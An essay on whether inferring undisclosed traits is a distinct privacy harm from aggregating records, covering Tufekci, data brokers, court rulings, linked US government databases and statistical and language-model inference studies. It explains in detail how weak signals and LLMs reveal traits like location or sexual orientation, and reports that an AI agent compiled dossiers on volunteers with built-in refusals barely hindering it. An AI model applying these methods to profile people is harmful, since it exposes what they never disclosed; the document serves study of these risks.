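# Profiling Versus Modelling: Is Inferring What People Never Disclosed a Distinct and More Serious Privacy Act Than Aggregating Data?

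## Tufekci's distinction and the terms it needs

Companies, political campaigns and public bodies hold large amounts of personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. People knowingly provide some of it, for example by answering a survey (disclosed data). Much more comes from recording what they do, such as what they buy, which links they click and where their phones travel (observed data). To learn more than any single record contains, an organisation can combine its separate records about a person into one file, which is aggregation. Or it can use a statistical model to predict something that appears in none of the records, such as the person's health, mood or politics. Such a prediction is an inferred attribute, and it has some probability of being right.

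Both practices have a long history. Retailers, charities and politicians bought magazine subscriber lists for decades because of what a subscription suggested about a person. A reader of *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, is more likely to vote Republican than a reader of *The Nation*. By the early 2010s, organisations had far more behavioural data and far better tools for finding patterns in it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2014 that campaigns were now doing two different things with data, which she called profiling and modelling.

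### Profiling and modelling in 2014

Tufekci drew the distinction in *Engineering the public* (2014), a paper in the journal *First Monday* on how election campaigns use data. She traces what she calls computational politics to six developments: the growth of big data, a shift from targeting demographic groups to targeting individuals, the power and opacity of computational models, the use of behavioural science to persuade, constant experiments on digital platforms, and the rise of the companies that own the platforms and the data.

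Tufekci uses "aggregate profiling" to mean combining the available data about a person to place them in a broad category with many others. Her example is the "environmental voter". A campaign might apply that label on the basis of a survey answer or a subscription to a conservation magazine, then send the same leaflet to everyone who has it. Modelling means computing new information about a person from a statistical relationship between the data held and the trait sought. A campaign can model a voter's environmental views even if none of its records about that voter mention the environment. To do so, it needs a group of people whose views it already knows (the training population), a pattern that links their views to more ordinary data about them, and the same ordinary data about the voter.

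The two operations also have different outputs. "Soccer mom" was an American campaign label for suburban mothers, and a strategist who relied on it sent them all the same message. A model can distinguish between two women of the same age who live in the same suburb and drive the same family car. It can give one a 30 per cent chance of switching parties and the other an 80 per cent chance, and the campaign can then spend its money on the second woman only.

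Tufekci restated the point for a wider audience in *Facebook and Engineering the Public*, an essay posted on Medium on 29 June 2014 and then on her blog, technosociology. She wrote that earlier campaigns had to settle for broad profiles that "never really fit anyone".

Tufekci thinks modelling adds individual precision, but she puts more weight on its ability to answer questions nobody has asked. A pollster who wants to know whether a voter is anxious about crime has to ask, and the voter can refuse, lie or hang up. A campaign with a good model doesn't need to ask. A model can also infer psychological traits that no voter file contains; she cites research that predicted personality from Facebook Likes. The person never finds out that anyone has learned anything. Modelling, Tufekci's essay says, means "having answers without making it known you are asking". In *Can we have platform capitalism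 without computational politics?* (2018), the sociologist Mark Carrigan reproduces a passage from the paper on the same imbalance, in which those who hold the data know a great deal about individuals, who do not know what the holders know.

Tufekci uses her terms less neatly than she defines them. In another passage that Carrigan quotes, she writes of "significantly more individualized profiling and modeling", as if both were becoming more personal. That fits badly with her definition of profiling as sorting people into broad groups. It is also unclear whether her own example of profiling already involves an inference, since a magazine subscription is only a hint about how someone votes.

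### A claim about power

Tufekci wrote the Medium essay in response to an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,000 users to see whether moods spread from person to person. One defender of the study had argued that a corporation trying to manipulate people is not intrinsically evil, since friends and relatives do it all the time. Tufekci replied that friends and relatives lack the tools of large institutions, which could now quietly model people's personalities and vulnerabilities, map their networks, and test which nudges worked on them. She called this "one of the biggest shifts in power between people and big institutions". She described the result as Gramscian, after the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, meaning that it controls people through seduction and consent more than through fear.

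Tufekci's argument is about politics. When she calls modelling "more powerful" than aggregate profiling, she is comparing what the two tools can do for whoever holds them. Turning that into a claim about privacy takes further argument. In her account, a campaign that does damage with inference also needs behavioural science, a channel to the individual and a way of running experiments. A prediction left unread in a database would persuade nobody, and a manipulative campaign can work perfectly well with a crude category. Greater power can also do good, and Tufekci later wrote that predicting depression before its clinical onset would be a boon for public health.

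So a reader can accept everything in the 2014 paper and still doubt that modelling is a separate privacy harm, let alone a more serious one. Anyone who claims it is a separate harm has to show that inferring a trait wrongs the person in a way that combining records does not, and that the wrong goes beyond what the organisation does next.

### Inference as a privacy problem

Tufekci wrote directly about privacy in *Think You're Discreet Online?* (2019), which *The New York Times* published in April of that year and Gulf News reprinted as *There is nothing like complete online privacy*. The article is addressed to people who believe they are protected because they stay off social media or post nothing about their religion, health or politics. Tufekci argues that "discretion no longer suffices to protect your privacy", because algorithms can infer moods, political beliefs, sexual orientation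 and health from data that seem to be about something else.

One of her examples is a 2017 study in which researchers used more than 40,000 Instagram photographs to identify signs of depression among 166 users, and did better than human judges who rated the pictures. Another concerns people who have never joined Facebook. Many people upload their contact lists to Facebook, and once a few of those lists include a non-member's phone number, the company can place that person in a social network. Since people tend to resemble their friends, it can then infer things about someone who gave it nothing. Tufekci concludes that individuals can no longer opt out.

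In the article, Tufekci also raises a worry that is nearly absent from the 2014 argument. Computational inference is statistical and "often gets things wrong", and she thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to trace an error to its source. Employers, insurers, landlords, lenders and colleges might all come to rely on such inferences. The fear about campaigns was that their models would work. A job applicant has a different complaint if an employer rejects her for a condition she does not have, and it is not obvious that one theory of privacy can cover both cases.

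Tufekci wrote that better-designed phones and rules on the collection and flow of data would help but would not be a complete solution. She also asked for laws that "directly regulate the use of computational inference", which would settle what organisations may infer, under what conditions, and with what accountability, disclosure and penalties. Here she comes closer to treating inference as a distinct kind of act than anything in the 2014 paper does. If inference were only a way of using collected data, good rules on collection and use might be enough.

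A month later, in an expert report for a Toronto law firm, the *Affidavit of Zeynep Tufekci* (2019), she gave a reason for thinking they are not enough. The report concerns Quayside, a waterfront district that Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google, planned to fill with sensors. Tufekci first discusses the danger that someone will identify people in supposedly anonymous records by combining them with other records. She then describes computational inference as "another danger". In her scenario, a company matches residents' walking patterns with their visits to therapists, learns which ways of walking predict depression, and deletes all the original data. The residents seem safe, but the company can now apply the pattern to people elsewhere in the world.

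Deleting the data ends an aggregated file but not a model already built from it, and the people the model later describes may have had no dealings with the people whose data built it. To predict depression in a stranger, though, the company still has to obtain data on how the stranger walks. Rules on collection would apply at that point, even if they did nothing about the pattern linking gait to depression.

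An example in the same affidavit, however, suggests that putting known facts together can be serious even without prediction. Tufekci discovered that Google had gone through her email and compiled a list of her purchases over several years. She calls the list "inferred", but every item on it was already in a message in her inbox. Software had recognised the receipts and put them in one place, which is much nearer to aggregation than to modelling. She considered the list a bigger risk than a break-in to her email, because an intruder would have to go through the purchases one at a time.

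### Provided, observed, derived, inferred

More precise terms help with cases like the purchase list. In 2014, the privacy specialist Martin Abrams proposed sorting personal data into four categories by origin. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* describes these categories and gives his estimate of how aware people are of each.

| Category | How the data arise | Example | Awareness |
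|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | The person supplies them by a deliberate act | An answer to a survey | High |
| Observed | Someone records the person's behaviour or presence | Location from a phone's sensor | Medium to low |
| Derived | Someone calculates or sorts using data already held | Average purchase per visit | Medium to low |
| Inferred | Someone applies statistical or more advanced analysis | Risk of developing a disease | Low |

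Modelling produces inferred data. Aggregate profiling belongs mostly with derived data, where Abrams lists classification by common attributes. The practical difference is that inferred data can mislead even when every input is correct. If a shop's sales records are right, the average purchase calculated from them is right too. But an estimate of disease risk is based on how other people with similar data turned out, so it can mislead about a particular patient.

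The boundaries are not always clear. Abrams counts a credit card purchase as provided data and loyalty card data as observed, though a single purchase can generate both. Purchases are better treated as observed, since the shopper intends to buy something, not to provide information about herself.

Other writers draw the line between derived and inferred data elsewhere or do without it. In *Profiling as inferred data* (2018), the legal scholar Bart Custers calls both kinds "inferred". Some inferences are precise, such as working out an age from a date of birth, and others are estimates, such as judging happiness from Facebook Likes. The OECD merges the two categories with little comment and gives credit scores as an example of derived data, whereas Abrams had listed them as inferred. Tufekci's argument depends on keeping the two categories separate.

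Abrams's awareness ratings also bear on Tufekci's argument. He rates awareness of inferred data as low, but he gives the same rating to facial images from security cameras, which are observed, so secrecy alone cannot set inference apart. Inference may differ in the kind of ignorance it involves. A shopper can know that a store logs every item she buys and still not know what the store could infer from the log.

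### "Profiling" in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines profiling much more broadly than Tufekci does. Under Article 4(4), profiling is any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", and in particular to analyse or predict matters such as work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, behaviour or movements. Prediction is therefore a central case of profiling in the legal sense, and the term includes the modelling that Tufekci contrasts with profiling.

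The details come from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, adopted in October 2017 and revised the following February. Under the guidelines, sorting people by known characteristics such as age, sex and height "does not necessarily lead to profiling", and whether it does depends on the purpose. A business that groups its customers by age to get a statistical overview, and draws no conclusion about any individual, is not profiling them in the legal sense, but a data broker that compiles records from several sources and sorts people into segments by their interests is profiling them. Sorting people into categories can therefore count as profiling, and the "environmental voter" would very probably fall within the definition.

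Another of their examples shows that the legal sense of profiling can apply without any prediction. A fine based only on a speed camera's evidence need not involve profiling. According to the Working Party, that changes if the authority monitors someone's driving over time and bases the amount on factors such as whether this is a repeat offence, although looking up earlier offences is aggregation. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, used a narrower concept of profiling in a 2010 recommendation, which excludes processing that involves no inference. This concept is closer to what Tufekci calls modelling.

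People arguing about whether "profiling" is harmful can easily misunderstand each other because of these differences, since a critic of modelling and a defender of ordinary customer categories may be using one word for two activities. The wording of the law cannot settle whether the activities differ morally, because legislators may put two acts under one rule either because they are alike or because one rule is easier to enforce.

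Two questions remain. The first is whether inferring a trait that someone never disclosed differs in kind from combining records about that person, or only carries the same activity further. The second is whether inference is worse. The answers can differ, because inference could be a distinct act yet often harmless, and a thorough file of verified facts could do more damage than any guess.

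## How separate records are combined into a profile

An organisation can combine records about a person without any theory of what people are like. It has to collect the records, work out which belong to the same person, and decide what to believe where they conflict. If it wants to act on the result, it also sorts the person into a group. Data brokers are companies that do all of this commercially, gathering information about people they mostly never deal with and selling it to other organisations.

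### From records to a segment

A data broker might take property deeds and court filings from local government, purchase histories from shops and subscriber lists from publishers. The FTC (2014), the US consumer protection agency, studied nine brokers and found that they typically obtained and shared data without consumers' knowledge. According to a summary of the study by the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, one broker held information on 1.4 billion consumer transactions and more than 700 billion data elements. Another added three billion records to its databases every month, and one had 3,000 data segments for nearly every US consumer.

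Those figures are twelve years old, but the trade continues, and public bodies are among its customers. In September, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* on the company's deal with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Thomson Reuters is best known for news, but it also sells searchable files of public and commercial records. Wilkinson describes the original contract, from six years earlier, as a critical building block of DHS's current surveillance apparatus.

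Collected records are of little use until the broker knows whose they are. Matching records that belong to the same person is called record linkage. If two records share a reliable identifier, such as an email address or a Social Security number, the broker can join them directly. Otherwise it compares names, birth dates and addresses and scores how well they agree, with a shared rare surname counting for more than a shared "Smith". It then sets a minimum score for a match. A low threshold produces files that mix two people's records, while a high one leaves the same person with several incomplete files.

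A match between records can be a matter of probability, just as an inferred attribute is. But the broker is unsure whose record it has, while a model's user is unsure whether the person has the trait. A bad match can still do a lot of damage. If a broker attaches a real bankruptcy to the wrong Maria Lopez, her file will be false.

Matched records also contradict each other, for example when one has an old address and another a new one, or when a surname changes after a wedding. The broker can keep the newest entry, prefer the source it trusts most, or store both. Government agencies face the same problem. In October 2026 the Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the US public pension system, "corrected" millions of files in its database of Social Security numbers. According to Robles (2026), in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*, the agency presented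 the work as fraud prevention, and at least one group raised concerns about it. If such a correction is wrong, everyone who relies on the file gets the wrong information.

Finally, the broker puts the person in a segment, a group that clients can pay to reach, such as "new parents". This is Tufekci's aggregate profiling, and the step where aggregation most easily turns into inference. A broker with a record of a birth already knows that the person is a new parent, but one that knows only that the person bought a pram is guessing, since the buyer may be a grandmother. The brokers in the FTC's study both combined data and made inferences, so their business as a whole is not a clear example of either.

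### Singling out one person

Joining records can reveal a great deal about a person without any guessing. Suppose a town has 100,000 people, half of them women, living in 20 neighbourhoods of 5,000 each. Their birth dates are spread evenly over 75 years, which gives about 27,400 possible dates.

| What someone knows about a resident | Average number of people who fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 100,000 |
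| Is a woman | 50,000 |
| Has a particular date of birth | 1.8 |
| Lives in a particular neighbourhood | 0.09 |

An average far below one means that most combinations of sex, birth date and neighbourhood match no resident. A woman who lives in the town has about a 91 per cent chance of being the only resident with her combination. In real towns, people are spread less evenly across the combinations. A student district has many people born within a few years of each other, and twin sisters who live together share a combination.

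Suppose a clinic releases a list of patients for research. It removes the names but leaves in sex, date of birth, neighbourhood and diagnosis. A voter roll gives names with sex, date of birth and neighbourhood. Anyone who has both lists can match entries on those three details and put names to the diagnoses of most patients who are on the roll.

A doctor made the diagnosis, the clinic recorded it, and the join showed that it was the woman's, so nobody had to predict anything. A model that had only her shopping records could at best have estimated that she was likely to have the illness. The join did what privacy specialists call "singling out", which doesn't strictly require a name, because a company with a file that fits exactly one person can already treat that person differently from everyone else.

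### Harm from facts that are already public

The clinic's list contained a secret, but it is harder to explain what is wrong with combining facts that anyone could have looked up. The compiler has not stolen or invented anything, and if each fact was harmless to publish, the collection may seem harmless too.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejected that conclusion in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), where he treats aggregation as a privacy harm separate from surveillance and disclosure. People reveal small parts of themselves in different settings and expect limits on what any one observer will find out. Combining the parts upsets that expectation. It also gives the compiler power over the person, and it can mislead decision-makers, who see the facts without their original context. On his blog, TeachPrivacy (2026), Solove also argues that the state gains "a vast amount of unchecked power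 and discretion" by amassing citizens' information.

A woman who has moved to get away from a violent former partner might appear in a staff directory, a running club's results and a property register. Each record is accurate and was reasonable to publish, but together they endanger her, because someone who finds all three knows where she works, where she is on Saturday mornings and where she lives.

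American courts have reached a similar idea through the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Police conduct a search if they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that drivers on public roads have no such expectation in their movements, since anyone can see the car. Under the mosaic theory, a long series of such observations can be a search even if no single one would be.

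In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device. The Court decided the case on the ground that attaching the device was a physical trespass, but five justices also agreed that the tracking invaded an expectation of privacy in the whole of a person's movements. They reasoned partly that following someone for a long time used to be so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was cataloguing every trip. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phone companies' records of which masts a phone connects to. The records in that case logged the suspect's location about 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining a week of them was a search and left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

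The theory can also favour the police. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, officers obtained data from Google on phones near the scene, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. A lower court reasoned, in an opinion excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that one short trip on its own does not show what a person does repeatedly, and so reveals too little to count.

In June 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of such data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a single journey can be to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. She added that Fourth Amendment protection has never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far", and that a time limit would leave judges guessing whether two hours, six hours or a day was too much.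 The Court did not decide whether the search was unreasonable, because the police had a warrant that the lower courts still have to assess.

Stevens & Lee's law firm commentary, *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. That seems right for phone location data, since courts no longer have to decide how many records add up to a search. But accumulation still matters to Kagan's argument. Google's records logged a phone's position every two minutes or so, to within about 20 metres, and police could choose any two hours they wanted after the event. The mosaic theory looked at how much data police had obtained, but Kagan calls this "a virtual panopticon" even though the extract was short, because the government can reach the whole collection.

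The rulings only partly support Solove. They restrict the government, not data brokers. They also concern one continuous stream of data, whereas a broker mainly joins streams from different sources. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, noted that a person's search history or payment log can reveal as much as a map of her movements, but on his reading the Fourth Amendment covers neither when another company holds them.

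### Dossiers compiled by an AI agent

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort it now takes to compile a file on someone, which matters if that effort used to protect people. The study used an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to search and reason over many steps. The researchers gave the agent the names and main affiliations of 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Human experts did the same task, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.

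| Who compiled the dossier | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, the agent achieves over 90 per cent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but no single row of the results supports all three figures. The agent cost less than $3 per person with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that version took about twice as long. The agent also made mistakes that the experts didn't. At 93 per cent accuracy, a dossier of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, alongside nearly six times as many true facts as a human expert found.

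Without web access, GPT-4o produced about four facts per person, none of them correct, so the models had not simply memorised these people. With ordinary web search and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found about nine facts, mostly accurate. When the agent ran it, it found 70, so most of the gain came from persistent searching and combining the results. Built-in refusals made little difference. The agent encountered them for 30 per cent of people with GPT-4o and only 3 per cent with the other two models. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results probably understate what an agent could do now.

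Academics are easy to profile because their careers depend on being findable, and universities, journals and conferences publish their work history in a standard form under their real names. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, as a worst case, and partly because such records are easy to verify. They then repeated the test with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own dossiers. The agent found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, slightly fewer than for the academics, and the volunteers rated 92 per cent as accurate. Thirty people is still a small sample, and those who agree to an audit may not resemble those who would refuse.

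Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. One person's dossier described a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home, and an estimate of disposable income based on restaurant visits. The journey was more or less visible in the dated posts once the agent had put them in order, but nobody had posted an income, so the agent had to infer it. The dossiers therefore mix aggregation with inference, and the totals don't show how much combining records would reveal by itself.

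### Linked government databases

Government files come closer to a pure case of aggregation. People often have no choice about supplying the information, and agencies can join the files by number without estimating anything. In the 1960s, officials in Washington proposed a national data centre to combine different agencies' records, probably by Social Security number. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974, whose drafters wanted to prevent "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen". The Act limits when one agency may disclose records to another. In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching and specified that they did not authorise a national data bank that merges or links other agencies' records.

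Since 2025 the federal government has moved in the opposite direction. President Donald Trump's executive order of 20 March 2025 on "information silos", listed in the Privacy + Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026), promotes sharing and consolidating unclassified records within and between agencies. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for a digital rights group that opposes the policy, traces it from the Department of Government Efficiency's access to agency systems to the sharing of agency data with ICE.

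The best-documented case is SAVE, a DHS system built to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Until May 2025, officials could search for only one person at a time, usually by an immigration number that most US-born citizens don't have. DHS then linked SAVE to the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) master file and allowed bulk searches. A state can now upload its voter roll with names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. The SSA's computers report whether each detail matches and return a citizenship code and any record of death.

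Tufekci's worry about errors applies even to this system, which looks up records and infers nothing. Immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the SSA until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit, so a code that was correct when entered may now list a citizen as a foreigner. DHS knew this and warned of "incomplete or false results" in internal documents cited in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that states had cancelled the registrations of some citizens whom SAVE had wrongly identified, and in June 2026 she struck down the expanded system for violating the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

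In the *DHS v. League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), the government argues that sharing Social Security data within the government is "not a cognizable injury at all", and that SAVE never identifies anyone as a noncitizen and only reports, in some cases, that it cannot confirm citizenship. On that view, nothing changes for the person when one agency learns what another already knows. Sooknanan had held that unlawful disclosure is itself a concrete harm. In September the Supreme Court let the system run again for now, by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

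NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, about one in 2,300, as potential non-citizens. The figure doesn't show how many of those flagged were citizens, which anyone judging the matching would need to know.

Tax records raise the same problem with higher stakes. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) described plans by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to supply home addresses to DHS automatically for deportations. An IRS engineer who had seen the design thought it "extremely likely" that DHS would receive wrong addresses and target the wrong people. The Treasury's inspector general for tax later found that the agreement between the IRS and ICE did not meet requirements for protecting the confidentiality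 and integrity of taxpayer data (Law360, *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*).

Combining records can worry people even when the records are correct. On 30 October 2026 the SSA gave notice of a Client Data System covering everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. The system puts earnings, benefits, citizenship, marriage history and staff notes from phone calls into a single record, according to Data Governance Signal's *23 attorneys general object to DHS access*. The SSA already held all of these fields in separate internal systems. Gibson (2026) reports in *Without the person's consent* that 23 state attorneys general have objected to a rule that would let DHS request records from the new system.

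## How a model infers what a person never disclosed

Modelling, unlike joining records, depends on data about other people. A supermarket's loyalty card scheme shows how the parts fit together.

### Learning from people who did disclose

Suppose the supermarket wants to know which of its card holders are pregnant. A few thousand of them have answered this question in a survey, so the supermarket can use them as its training population. It makes a table with a row for each of these customers, a column for each product, and a last column for the customer's answer. Software then fits a formula to the table by finding the product weights that best reproduce the answers. The supermarket can now use the formula to estimate the probability that each of the millions of customers who didn't answer the survey is pregnant.

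A supermarket can predict that a customer is pregnant even if she has never disclosed it. It has her shopping records, and other women have revealed the connection between shopping and pregnancy by answering a survey, perhaps willingly in return for a voucher. If she refuses to take the survey, the formula barely changes, because thousands of others took it. To prevent the prediction, she would have to hide her shopping, and she doesn't know which purchases matter.

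The supermarket also assumes that women who answer surveys shop like women who don't. If women who keep a pregnancy quiet are careful about what they buy on a loyalty card, the formula will predict poorly for them, even though they are the people the supermarket most needs it for.

### How weak signals add up

Several purchases can together be a strong signal even if each one reveals little. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how these weak signals combine.

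Suppose the base rate of pregnancy among the customers is 5 per cent. The odds that a customer picked at random is pregnant are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among pregnant customers than among the rest. If 30 per cent of pregnant customers have switched to unscented soap and only 10 per cent of the others have, the ratio is 3. To update the odds, the supermarket multiplies them by the ratio for each signal in turn.

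| What the supermarket has seen | Likelihood ratio | Odds of pregnancy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| She switched to unscented soap | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| She stopped buying wine | 4 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| She started buying ginger biscuits | 2.5 | 30 to 19 | 61% |

The odds of pregnancy have risen thirtyfold (3 × 4 × 2.5), although many people do each of these things for other reasons and none of the purchases refers to pregnancy. The strongest signal alone would have raised the probability to only about 17 per cent.

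Counting customers gives the same answer. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 customers are pregnant. If 30, 40 and 25 per cent of them show the first, second and third signals respectively, then 150 show all three. Among the other 95,000, 10 per cent show each signal, so 95 show all three. The supermarket finds 245 customers with all three signals, of whom 150, or 61 per cent, are pregnant. It will send pram advertisements to the other 95 by mistake.

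The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, both among pregnant customers and among the rest. People on a health drive may give up wine and change their soap at the same time, and then the two signals partly repeat each other. If the ginger biscuits added nothing to what the supermarket already knew, the probability would stay at 39 per cent. A common way to deal with such overlaps is logistic regression, which adds up weights instead of multiplying ratios:

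log(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here each x is 1 if the customer shows the signal and 0 if she doesn't. The software calculates all the weights (the b's) together, so it splits the weight between two signals that carry the same information.

### What Facebook Likes revealed

Researchers were inferring traits in this way before Tufekci wrote about it. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) lists early work that predicted hidden traits from social network data with a modified Bayes model, and gender from film ratings. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* mentions another project that used the browsing histories of 250,000 people to infer their age, gender, race, education and income.

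In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, the study Tufekci relied on, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) distinguished data that someone has recorded from "information that can be statistically predicted from such records", much as Tufekci did a year later. Their sample was 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles, test scores and Likes. A Like is a click that shows approval of a page, such as one for a band or a brand. The median volunteer had 68 Likes.

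The researchers built a table like the supermarket's, with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a volunteer had clicked. Nearly all the cells were empty, so they used singular-value decomposition to compress the columns into 100 components, each a weighted combination of Likes. They used these components to predict each trait, with logistic regression for traits with two values, such as gender, and linear regression for traits on a scale, such as age. To test the regressions, they split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted them on nine groups and predicted the traits of the tenth, and repeated this for each group.

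| What the model had to tell apart | Score |
|---|---|
| African Americans and Caucasian Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Whether the person's parents stayed together until the person was 21 | 60% |

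The paper's abstract says that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88 per cent of cases. That figure is an AUC (area under the curve), not the share of men labelled correctly. Given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figures of 95 per cent for ethnicity and 85 per cent for party also describe pairs, with one person from each group. Picking out the gay men in a crowd is much harder than choosing between two men when exactly one of them is gay. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a program that called every man straight would have labelled 95.7 per cent of them correctly and still had an AUC of 50 per cent.

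Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had clicked on explicitly gay pages, such as "Being Gay", so the model had to rely on popular pages that were only moderately indicative, such as "Britney Spears". Some useful Likes had no obvious connection with the trait they predicted. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Even one random Like gave the model some predictive power, and each further Like added less than the one before.

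For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. For the other personality traits and satisfaction with life, it was between 0.17 and 0.30.

The study best supports Tufekci's claim about psychological traits in the case of openness. When people take the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.50, so a prediction that correlates with their score at 0.43 is nearly as good as giving them the test again. For the other traits, the predictions were only about half as reliable as the questionnaire. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar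 correlations of between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation between people, which may be worth a lot to an advertiser with a million targets, but the advertiser learns rather little about any one of them.

Tufekci's remark about having answers without anyone knowing that you are asking is true of the voter, but the researchers still needed people who had disclosed their traits. They had personality scores because 54,373 people had filled in a questionnaire. They took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on people's profiles, so they tested the model only on people who had disclosed it. Gay men who hide their orientation may well choose their Likes differently. The study makes it likely that such a model would work on people who do not disclose the trait, but did not measure how well.

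Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, came closer to testing what modelling adds to a broad demographic category. In a sample of 2,623 Americans, Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to socio-demographic variables explained a further 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in income. The behavioural data therefore contained information about income that the demographic variables lacked, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

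### Language models and ordinary text

In all of these studies, inferring a new trait required a new set of people who had disclosed it. Large language models have mostly removed that requirement. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, in which millions of people mention where they live or what their job is while writing about something else. As a by-product, the model learns how these details relate to the rest of what people write, so anyone can paste in a stranger's comments and ask where the stranger lives.

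*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) established this. In one of its examples, a commenter mentions a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne because the hook turn is a manoeuvre used particularly there. The phrase works like the supermarket's signals, but its likelihood ratio is so high that a single such signal may be enough.

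Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer up to eight traits for each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex, and was 86.2 per cent for location. The researchers estimate that the model did the work at a hundredth of the cost of a human reader and in less than a two-hundredth of the time.

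GPT-4's answer counted as right when it matched a human reader's. The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles by reading them, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, and did not ask the users about themselves. If a reader and the model both took a joke literally, the answer counted as correct, and traits that no reader could detect were not tested. About a quarter of the labels were in the easiest category, which the paper illustrates with a writer who mentions having a Masters degree "in my pocket". That writer disclosed the degree, so finding it hardly requires a model. The study therefore shows mainly that a machine can do cheaply what a patient human reader can do, although GPT-4 often worked out from the text alone what the human readers had needed the name of the forum to infer.

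Two further tests support the claim that no purpose-built training set is needed. In one, GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2 per cent of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition, trained on 3,000 labelled users, scored 82.2 per cent on a different sample from the same source. In the other test, GPT-4 predicted traits from American census records. For place of birth, income and gender, it did almost as well as conventional classifiers trained on about 100,000 of those records.

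Removing the obvious clues helped only partly. The researchers ran the Reddit comments through commercial software that deletes places, ages, organisations and similar details, but slang and references to local habits remained. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 per cent, which is still high given that the software had tried to delete every place name.

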